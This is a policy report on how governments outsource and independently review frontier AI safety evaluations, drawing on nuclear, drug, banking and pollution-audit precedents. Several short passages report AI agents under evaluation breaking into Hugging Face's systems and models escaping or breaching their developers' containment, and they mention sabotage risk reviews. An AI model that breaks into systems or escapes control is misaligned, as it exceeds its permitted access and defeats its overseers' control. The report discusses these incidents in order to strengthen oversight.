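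As a result, the same organisations keep appearing. SecureBio had a contract with US CAISI before it joined the European consortium (SecureBio, 2026). SaferAI, another member, received £63,542.92 from UK AISI to review the institute's risk assessment methods. DSIT (2025) recorded one bid for that contract and an "absence of competition for technical reasons". Pattern Labs has also worked for OpenAI and Anthropic.

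Sharing suppliers has some advantages. SecureBio will bring its existing Virology Capabilities Test to the Commission, so officials do not have to pay for a new one. Using the same test should also make results from several countries easier to compare. SaferAI could apply in Brussels what it learned from examining British methods, as far as confidentiality allows.

Two governments that use a test written by the same firm may believe they have two opinions when they really have one. If two independent evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If both governments use the same test and the fault is in the test, the chance stays close to 20%, and agreement between American and European officials would be much less reassuring than it looked.

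Governments and developers also compete for the same specialists' time, especially in the weeks before a big release. Officials should at least find out how much of a supplier's income comes from the companies it will test, because that dependence can matter even when the government pays for the work.

More money alone would not fix the shortage quickly, because a contract signed in London can take people away from a project in Brussels. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving academics extra training and part-time work as auditors, since many already have the technical skills. The 18 bids for UK AISI's cyber and autonomy contract are mildly encouraging. Some may have come from general consultancies, but officials had a real choice, unlike when they hired Pattern Labs seventeen months earlier.

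### Nuclear regulators and the intelligent customer

Nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar shortage for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can compel operators and shut down reactors, has relied on the Energy Department's national laboratories since it began work in 1975. Sandia National Laboratories develops MELCOR for the commission, a computer program that simulates how a reactor core melts and where the radioactive material goes. The commission's own engineers also run the program, so they can check an operator's safety analysis without asking Sandia.

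The obvious weakness of the arrangement is that the laboratories belong to a department that promotes nuclear power. This became a serious problem in the 1980s, when the department was preparing to apply for a licence to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The laboratories could hardly help both the applicant and the commission that would judge the application. In 1987 the commission set up a separate research centre at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas to advise it on nuclear waste without that conflict. AI institutes could copy this by guaranteeing a specialist firm several years of work on condition that it takes nothing from developers. This would cost more than hiring the firm for single projects, and the firm would become dependent on the government instead.

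Rules on conflicts of interest work only if someone enforces them. In the 1990s the commission paid the contractor SAIC for advice on whether companies could recycle slightly radioactive material. SAIC certified that it had no conflicts, although it had business ties to companies and a trade group with an interest in recycling. In 2008 a jury found that SAIC had broken its contract and made false claims. In 2010, about a decade after the commission ended the work, an appeals court overturned the false-claims verdict because of faulty jury instructions and sent that part back for another trial. An AI institute that learned of a conflict so late would have relied on the advice through many generations of models.

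Britain's nuclear regulator has focused on the abilities of the organisation that hires the contractors. The operator of Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland, is a clear example of a public body that contracted out the knowledge it needed. It had handed much of the work to contractors, and in 1998 the regulator's inspectors found that this reorganisation had badly weakened the operator's management and technical base. They made 143 recommendations.

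The regulator now expects every nuclear operator to be an "intelligent customer" that knows why it needs a contractor and what a good result would look like. The operator's own staff must understand the work well enough to notice mistakes while the contractor can still correct them, and to review the result before anyone relies on it. The operator remains responsible for safety whoever did the work. Its licence also requires it to keep adequate staff and money, and to control organisational changes that could affect safety, so it cannot gradually cut its experts until nobody there understands the reactor.

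An intelligent customer needs enough expertise to judge a contractor's work, but doesn't have to be able to do all of it itself. An airline's chief engineer, for example, can judge an engine repair without personally rebuilding the engine. For a set of biology tests, an AI institute might need one biologist who can tell a hard question from an obscure one, an engineer who can rerun the tests and part of a statistician's time. Those people should be able to explain the result to a minister without the contractor's help, and know what they would do if the contractor suddenly went out of business.

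The British rule applies to nuclear operators, and AI institutes face no equivalent. UK AISI probably meets the standard in its main fields because its staff test models themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that non-profits around the world use evaluation tools UK AISI built. The EU AI Office had over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit therefore had about seven people for each of the tender's six lots, and they have other duties too. The European Commission (2026) expected to recruit about 40 more people on fixed-term contracts in 2027, including technology specialists and lawyers, to strengthen enforcement.

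### Whether consultants weaken the bodies that hire them

Critics think using consultants does gradual damage, because officials who hand over the interesting work learn less and need more help next time. Lord Agnew, then a British minister, wrote in 2020 that reliance on consultants "infantilises" the civil service by depriving its brightest people of the most challenging problems.

Some of the best statistical evidence comes from English hospitals. In *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues (2019) followed 120 hospital trusts from 2009/10 to 2012/13. The trusts each spent about £1.2 million a year on management consultants on average, and those that spent more tended to be less efficient. In a later study, several of the same researchers found that using consultants also increased a trust's future demand for them.

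These findings cast doubt on the assumption that consultants pay for themselves, but they don't prove that consultants caused the inefficiency. Struggling hospitals are more likely to hire consultants, and researchers can only partly adjust for this. A randomised trial avoids the problem. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged five months of free consulting for randomly selected Indian textile plants, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. However, textile plants are very different from public bodies, and the consultants mainly taught the plants' managers better methods that they could keep using.

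*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020), a study of American federal agencies, supports the nuclear regulator's approach more directly. Better staff might choose to work in offices with easier contracts, so the researchers used the deaths of certain employees, which changed an office's competence without any manager choosing it. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. The harm from contracting out therefore seems to depend a good deal on the competence of the staff who remain to manage the contracts.

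None of this research covers AI institutes. The hospital findings are most relevant to contracts like KPMG's, where outsiders do the thinking that managers would otherwise do, and least relevant to Prolific's. UK AISI's spending also looks fairly moderate. Its contracts with Prolific, Rethink Priorities, Smarter Society, Mila, Pattern Labs and SaferAI, plus £348,959 for RAND Europe to develop ways of monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure (Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* page), total about £13.7 million. This is about a fifth of one year's funding, and the contracts were signed over more than a year. The institute has other suppliers, so the true share is higher.

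A small institute with little money for permanent staff is at greater risk, because a contractor's fee is often easier to get approved than a new post. To transfer skills, it could require in each contract that its own staff work alongside the supplier and run the final round of tests. If the staff could not run the tests, the institute would find out while the supplier was still under contract to teach them.

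## The case for review by independent experts

Expert review is cheap because the state or the developer has already paid for the tests. If five specialists each spend ten days on a safety report at £700 a day, the review costs £35,000, about 8% of the average Alignment Project grant. Because the specialists didn't do the work under review, they also have no reason to defend it.

Colleagues who write a safety report together tend to share its assumptions, and more tests may not expose a mistake in their reasoning. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the survey evidence behind this argument, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had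 overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. If AI made a company's researchers three times as fast, the company would still need them, but it could reach a dangerous capability in perhaps a third of the time.

Few developers have promised much independent checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. The researchers work at SaferAI, which sells reviews and so has some interest in finding a need for them, and a company may do more than its policy promises. But the researchers published the quotations behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

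### Policy, methods and safety evidence

Some expert panels advise governments on AI policy in general, and governments can use or ignore their advice. The UN General Assembly created one with 40 members in August 2025. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its first brief examined an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable ones, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

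Peer review of a public institute's own methods is a narrower job, which might involve checking whether a set of biology questions measures what it is meant to measure, or whether a study had enough participants. Very little outside review of UK AISI's or US CAISI's methods is public. UK AISI hired SaferAI to review its risk assessment methods, but the contract notice does not include the findings. NIST invites comments on US CAISI's draft guidance from anyone, including the companies that US CAISI tests. Both institutes also publish research and run joint tests with foreign counterparts. This scrutiny is useful, but it is not the same as having an outside team examine the records of one evaluation and publish an opinion.

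Reviewers can also examine a developer's safety evidence, and METR's work for Anthropic is the best-documented example. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge whether the public version left out anything important. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. METR reviewed two versions, from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to change the public report to resemble the later one. The review probably prompted some of those changes, though Anthropic might have made others anyway.

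No law required Anthropic to ask for any of this. Its August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company, could have requested an outside review but had not. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that if he were the trust, he would at least request one next time.

| | Advice on policy | Peer review of an institute's methods | Review of a developer's evidence |
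|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | Governments or international bodies | Usually the institute | Usually the developer, unless a law says otherwise |
| What they are paid | Often expenses or a modest fee | A fee from the institute | Nothing, a fee from the developer, or public money |
| What they see | Mostly published research | Test methods and perhaps raw results | Whatever the developer shares, sometimes without redactions |
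| Is the opinion public? | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes, subject to confidentiality terms |
| Must anyone answer it? | Rarely | Rarely | Only if a law or an agreement requires it |

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has gone furthest in giving outside reviewers a legal role. Article 68 of the AI Act establishes a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office and national authorities enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The AI Office needs the help, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, days before the Commission gained power to demand access to models, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

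The European Commission's scientific panel has 60 members, the legal maximum, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one listed field, such as model evaluation, cyberattacks or measuring computing power. At least four-fifths of members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of those countries. According to the nationalities in the Commission's list of members, 49 of the 60 do. Italy already has three members, so the Commission could not add a fourth Italian, however well qualified.

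Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years, shares worth more than €10,000 in any one relevant company, and relevant interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. The Commission can instead exclude a member from particular discussions or votes.

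The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. Members can issue one if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

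- At least a simple majority of members, 31 out of 60, must vote for the alert, which has to give reasons and describe the relevant facts.
- The AI Office has two weeks to process it. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start only once it has received the answer.
- The office then decides whether to use the Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate the model or require changes. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert.

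The European Commission's *Article 90* provides that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so 31 experts can warn the AI Office but cannot make it act. The regulation also does not expressly require the office to explain why it has closed an alert. However, the office must give reasons if it refuses a request for information. The member leading a task can ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer if at least a third of the panel agrees.

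The rules on pay make alerts a little less likely. Members receive fees for leading or contributing to tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for work the panel starts on its own initiative. A professor who spent three weeks documenting a danger the office had not asked about would presumably do it unpaid.

The panel has made a modest start. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control, and then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. On 23 November the members met in person for the first time and discussed which risks to work on. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*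 mentions no qualified alert. Helping to write the questions may still have been the most useful thing the panel could do, because developers have to answer the Commission but not individual academics.

### Reactors, medicines and banks

In 1956 an earlier version of the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the Atomic Energy Commission in a letter that there was too little evidence to be sure a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe there. The commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, allowed construction anyway and kept the letter from the public. Because of this secrecy, Congress wrote the committee into law in 1957, required it to review applications for power reactors and made its reports public. Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, after a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant.

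The modern committee has up to fifteen members, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints for four-year terms. They question both the applicant and the commission's staff, then write a public letter, and the staff normally reply in writing. The committee cannot refuse a licence, but because it is established by law, only Congress can abolish it. In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum that the law required and to focus its reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues.

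The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also seeks advice from committees of outside experts. They usually vote in public on whether a medicine or device is safe and effective, so researchers can measure how often the agency departs from their advice. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross studied 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA's final action differed from the recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases the agency was more restrictive than its advisers, so it was less restrictive than they advised after only about one meeting in eighteen.

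The FDA follows its advisory committees less often when they vote against a drug. Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023) studied votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency approved 97% of the new drugs its committees supported and about a third of those they opposed. In some of the latter cases, the company may have produced better evidence after the vote. But in 2021 the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab although none of the eleven committee members had voted to accept its one positive trial as primary evidence that it worked. Three members resigned. Because the votes were public, doctors and insurers knew that the experts disagreed with the agency, and many were reluctant to prescribe or pay for the drug.

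Unlike either committee, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a report on a bank or other firm by a "skilled person", typically an accountant, lawyer or specialist consultant, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The firm pays for the report. It may propose a reviewer for the regulator to approve, or the regulator can appoint one directly. The firm's staff and suppliers must cooperate with the reviewer, who reports to the regulator.

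The review of the Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of struggling small businesses was thorough but slow. The authority announced it in January 2014, and the consultancies Promontory and Mazars delivered their final report in September 2016. They found that inappropriate treatment had been widespread. The authority published only summaries, citing legal limits on releasing confidential information, and a parliamentary committee published the full report in February 2018. An AI review that took this long would describe a model its developer had retired long before. However, unlike a developer approached by UK AISI, the bank could not refuse the review.

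American states are starting to require something similar for AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an Illinois law that requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028.

### Reviewers' ties to developers

AI companies employ, fund or work with many of the people who know the most about their models. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) warned the European Commission about this in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), before the Commission chose its panel. The ICCL argued that companies had invested so heavily in universities and think tanks that officials would have to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest rather than simply "manage" the conflicts. It also warned that developers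 could get official decisions overturned in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. In a similar case in March 2024, the EU's highest court annulled a refusal to authorise a medicine because an expert had links to a competing product.

The panel would have been much weaker if it had excluded everyone with a tie to a developer. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024, Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for developers, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. They know what a company can hide from an outside tester because they have done the work. The Commission's rule is clearer for experts who personally have a contract with a developer than for those whose employer has one.

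Evidence from medicine suggests that financial ties to a single company are more worrying than ties to several competitors. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) found that committee members with ties only to the company under review were more likely to vote in its favour. Their odds of doing so were about 1.5 times those of members with no ties, which would turn an even chance into 60%. For members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's, the odds were about five times those of members with no ties, which would turn an even chance into 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias. If AI is similar, an evaluator who works for four developers is a safer choice than one who depends on a single developer, although both might hesitate to criticise the industry as a whole.

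Reviewers can have ties to the government too. Adam Gleave, another panel member, co-founded FAR.AI, which leads the group developing the AI Office's tests for weapons risks, so he would be a poor choice to review those tests. Nicolas Moës, the vice-chair, has been executive director of The Future Society, one of three organisations behind an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the rules on frontier AI fully, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A developer facing a fine would surely raise this connection. The declaration form covers public positions as well as money, and the Commission could handle both cases by choosing other panel members.

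The same few experts also appear on several panels. Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel, co-chairs the UN panel and advises UK AISI's Alignment Project. He is an obvious choice for each, but the opinions of panels that share members are not fully independent.

### Reviews and release dates

The EU panel first met in person 175 days after its appointment. If AI systems' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November, they would have roughly tripled in that time. The special meeting in October took place more than ten weeks after the Hugging Face breach and after the UN panel had published its brief.

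A sixty-member panel can be useful without meeting in full. The regulation lets the Commission give a task to one lead expert and two contributors, who could start within days. It also lets the panel adopt a "silence procedure" for voting, under which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. This may help little with alerts, which need a majority of all members.

Small teams can also fall behind. On 8 May 2026, METR published its review of the 27 April version of Anthropic's argument about automated research. The review applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and UK AISI had already tested Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. METR's criticism could still help Anthropic write a better argument for Mythos, but readers could not use the review to judge whether Mythos was safe.

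### Advice that officials can ignore

Making expert advice binding would be a mistake. Reviewers see only part of the evidence, are unelected, and do not face the consequences if a useful product is banned or a dangerous one released. The FDA's record also shows that an agency can have good reasons to be stricter than its advisers. Binding advice would probably also lead governments to choose experts who are less likely to challenge them.

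An agency can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA held 50 meetings of its drug committees in 2012 and only 18 in 2021. Since 2007, US law has required the agency either to refer a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee before approving it or to explain why it did not. The explanation takes very little effort, which may be why the rule did not prevent the decline. The EU panel is better protected because it can issue an alert without being asked, and it would be better protected still if the AI Office had to publish its reasons for closing an alert.

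### Terms for a useful review

The government should choose the reviewers before anyone knows which model they will examine. It could keep a list of a dozen specialists with published declarations of interest and have three of them on call each month. Paying each of the three for five days a month at £700 a day would cost £126,000 a year. A developer could object to a reviewer by identifying a specific conflict of interest, but could not propose a replacement.

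Reviewers need to see the unredacted safety report and the main evidence behind it, and to question the people who wrote it. Their opinion should state which version of the model and which uses they considered. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a fresh assessment for each new version. For a small update, reviewers might need only a day to decide whether their earlier opinion still applies.

The deadline should depend on the release date. For example, a developer could submit its report four weeks before a planned release, and the reviewers could give their opinion two weeks later. If they had too little time or evidence to reach a conclusion, they should be free to say so, and nobody should be able to present this as approval.

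The government should publish the opinion, including any dissent, after removing only hazardous details and genuine trade secrets. The developer and the responsible agency should each have to reply publicly within two weeks and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. UK AISI and US CAISI could ask for these terms in their voluntary agreements with developers, but imposing them on a company that refused would require a law. Either institute could adopt the same terms for reviews of its own methods immediately and without outside approval.

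## Industry money and independent judgement

Keeping three expert reviewers on call would cost a government little more than employing one senior official. Testing every new model for several kinds of danger costs far more, and many people think AI companies should pay for it because they create the risk and profit from the products. Kalkar and colleagues add the economist Steven Shavell's argument that a firm engaged in a risky activity knows more about the danger than anyone else, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing it.

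Others fear that whoever pays will shape the findings. An evaluator can please a client without lying, by choosing easier tasks, stopping once the model has passed, or interpreting an ambiguous result generously. In medicine, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored drug and device studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference, some of which probably came from earlier choices, such as which rival treatment to test the drug against.

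How much influence the money buys depends on who chooses the evaluator and whether the payer can stop paying. A developer that hires its own evaluator negotiates the terms and can hire a different one next year. A donor may let someone else choose the recipients, but it can decline to give again. A company that owes a fee by law can neither choose its evaluator nor stop paying. Drug companies, for example, have paid the FDA to review their applications since 1992. The fee for a major new drug is now more than $4 million, and the company owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

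### Company gifts to British research

OpenAI's £5.6 million gift to the Alignment Project makes up about a fifth of the fund, enough for roughly twelve average awards. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money does not influence selection and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects that the fund can support. This is believable because UK AISI announced the gift together with the sixty winners.

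OpenAI's assurance does not cover the other companies. UK AISI lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the programme's backers at its launch in July 2025, before the first round had closed. The programme's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. UK AISI could settle any doubts by publishing which funders used their own criteria and how much their scores counted.

The grants pay for research into methods, which produces no findings about OpenAI's products that the company could try to soften. UK AISI does test those products, but it has no power to require access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic probably influence the institute more by controlling access to their models than through gifts of this size.

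In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The pledge consists of computing time. Dina (2026) noted in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that none of it was under contract yet, and Nvidia still had to agree on the providers, the technical design and the commercial terms. Researchers will get the computing time through British cloud companies that are Nvidia's partners.

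Nvidia has chosen some of the recipients. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) lists the Oxford-led laboratory BOLD, the UCL-led laboratory SOFAIR, and Imperial College London. These three will share part of the computing, and most of the computing will go to the wider research community, but the article does not identify who will choose among the other applicants. Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026) reports that a week after the announcement, Imperial had given no details of which projects or departments would benefit.

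The research will use Nvidia's OpenShell software and its Sentry reference design. A team that has spent years building safeguards with one company's tools may be slow to conclude that the tools are the problem, even if Nvidia never asks about the team's findings.

The largest offer is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

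The lab will be an independent non-profit. A scientific advisory committee will draw on universities, industry and charities, but the government has yet to give details of it. The announcement does not specify who will divide the credits among projects. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that it also named no director, site or start date, and did not specify what period the public money covers.

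Credits usually cost the donor less than their face value. If a company spends £40 to supply computing that it sells for £100, a gift of £100 million in credits costs it £40 million. The lab also cannot use credits to pay a virologist, or spend them on a rival's model even if that model turns out to be better.

The lab has little conflict of interest while it works on vaccines. But its remit also includes biological risks that AI makes worse, so it could have to consider whether a donor's newest model helps people make weapons. The government could leave that question to UK AISI, which will get £120 million from the same package, according to a City AM report that Stan cites.

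### Pollution auditors and credit ratings

The best experimental evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories that were likely to pollute heavily needed a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, which could shut the factories down. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. With the regulator's help, they divided 473 plants at random into two groups for two years. One group kept the existing system. In the other group:

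- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit;
- a second team went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked in both groups became more truthful only where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

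In response, the plants cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The regulator later adopted random assignment for its audit scheme.

Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so they could not say exactly how much each contributed. A government that moved the money into a pool but skipped the repeat measurements might get much less benefit. Rechecking would also be harder for AI evaluators. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but two competent teams testing whether the same model helps with cyberattacks can get different answers because one wrote better prompts. They would need to keep full records of their tests so that a third team could find out why they disagreed.

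The fall in emissions also depended on a regulator that could punish plants, but a developer would not have to change anything in response to an equally honest report to UK AISI.

Credit ratings are the best-known example of failure when the seller pays for the assessment. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade securities backed by mortgages, and investors relied on the grades. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

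The conflict of interest does not explain all of this, because the agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Cleaner evidence comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it. After it switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase came in the bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in high fees.

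In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never set up the board. Companies kept the power to choose their examiners, despite a financial crisis and good evidence for taking it away.

### The Health Effects Institute

American car makers and their regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), have shared the cost of air pollution research since 1980 through the Health Effects Institute in Boston. The EPA provides about half of the institute's core funding, and vehicle makers around the world provide the rest. The institute has no power to compel anyone, although the EPA can set emission limits and punish companies that break them.

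One committee of scientists chooses the research and a different committee reviews the results. Both work independently of the sponsors and of each other. The two sponsors also have different interests. The car makers would object if the institute exaggerated the harm from exhaust fumes, and the EPA would object if it played the harm down.

The institute's most useful work was probably its reanalysis of two studies that industry had attacked. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that adults in the most polluted of six American cities had a death rate 26% higher than those in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. A second study, of about 550,000 people, found a 17% gap between the most and least polluted areas. The EPA relied on both when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised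 the participants confidentiality.

Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent check. A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa compared the data with samples of the original records, repeated the calculations and tried other statistical methods. In 2000 it reported gaps of 28% and 18%, almost the same as the original figures. But it also found that the effect was weaker among people with more education, and that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths as well. Car makers had helped pay for the work, so their allies could hardly dismiss it as the EPA's own opinion.

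The institute has also corrected research that overstated the harm from pollution. In 2002 a team at Johns Hopkins, whose study the institute had funded, found that the default settings of a statistics program had distorted its results. The corrected estimate of how much daily deaths rise with particle pollution was roughly half to two-thirds of the original. The institute published the correction and had experts review similar studies by other groups.

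A similar arrangement could work well for disputes about methods in AI safety. If a government study found that a model helps novices with laboratory work, and the developer replied that the tasks were unrealistic, a jointly funded institute could examine the participants' records under confidentiality rules and rerun the analysis. The air pollution reanalysis took about three years, so this approach would be much less useful for deciding whether a company should release a model next month.

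Car makers also had a practical reason to contribute. In 1977 Congress had barred them from using emission controls that themselves created an unreasonable health risk, so they needed research that the EPA would believe. AI developers in most countries have no comparable duty yet, so a developer could leave a joint institute after its first unwelcome finding.

### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay into a pooled fund for hiring evaluators. These evaluators, which they call independent verification organisations (IVOs), would be private bodies that a government or another authority has approved to assess AI systems. The approving body would not carry out evaluations itself. A separately governed fund administrator within that body would collect the money and hire the IVOs. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would help run the fund.

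Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, companies would pay in advance. The fee would depend on the company's size and on how much work its models were likely to create, given their complexity and any major updates. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and the fees. This resembles the way American law funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects company auditors. But those fees pay only for the inspectors, and companies still hire their own auditors, whereas the proposal would not let companies do the hiring.

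The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

- the evaluations themselves;
- a protected reserve for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting;
- grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators;
- public reports on the combined findings;
- administration, security, appeals and financial audits.

The reserve would do much the same job as the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

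To get work, an evaluator would submit a plan stating what question it would answer, how, and what access it needed. A committee whose members served fixed terms and published their conflicts of interest would first check that each plan was technically adequate, then compare the prices of those that passed. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

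The committee would therefore have more discretion than the researchers in Gujarat, who assigned auditors at random. Some discretion is unavoidable, because a firm that tests AI tutors in classrooms may know nothing about viruses. But discretion also gives companies a reason to lobby the committee. The committee could reduce this problem by deciding only which firms are qualified, then choosing among them at random.

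The fund would pay evaluators for completed stages of work, whatever the result, with no bonus for a favourable finding or for discovering more failures. The administrator would not see the findings, because it would need to know only that the evaluator had followed its plan and used qualified people.

University laboratories would mainly check whether the tests work. Kalkar and colleagues include academic laboratories among their "validation institutions", alongside measurement bodies such as NIST. These institutions would study evaluation methods and share test materials and protocols so that others could repeat the work. For example, a university could give the same cyber test to several models and to human specialists, then check whether the scores predicted success against a realistic network. If the scores did not, evaluators would have to stop using even a popular test for that purpose.

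This work suits universities well because it takes time, produces publishable results and does not require a decision about any company's next release. Grants from the third account could pay for it. The approving body would have to make sure that the laboratory checking a method neither invented it nor earned money from it.

Kalkar and colleagues work at organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, and some of these organisations might benefit from a large fund for evaluators. That is a reason to look closely at the budget, but the basic idea matches the evidence from Gujarat. The main voluntary alternative is a trust. Meta put $130 million into one for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over the company's decisions to remove posts. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board depends on Meta to top up the trust, so Meta still decides whether the board survives in the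 long term.

### The 2026 state laws

American states have started to write rules for private evaluators, with very different obligations for companies.

| | California | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | SB 813 | SB 315 | HB 5222 |
| Must developers get an evaluation? | No | Yes, every year from 2028, if they are large enough | No |
| Who approves evaluators? | The Government Operations Agency | The law names no approving body | The Department of Consumer Protection |
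| Number of evaluators | No stated limit | No stated limit | Up to five, in a pilot |

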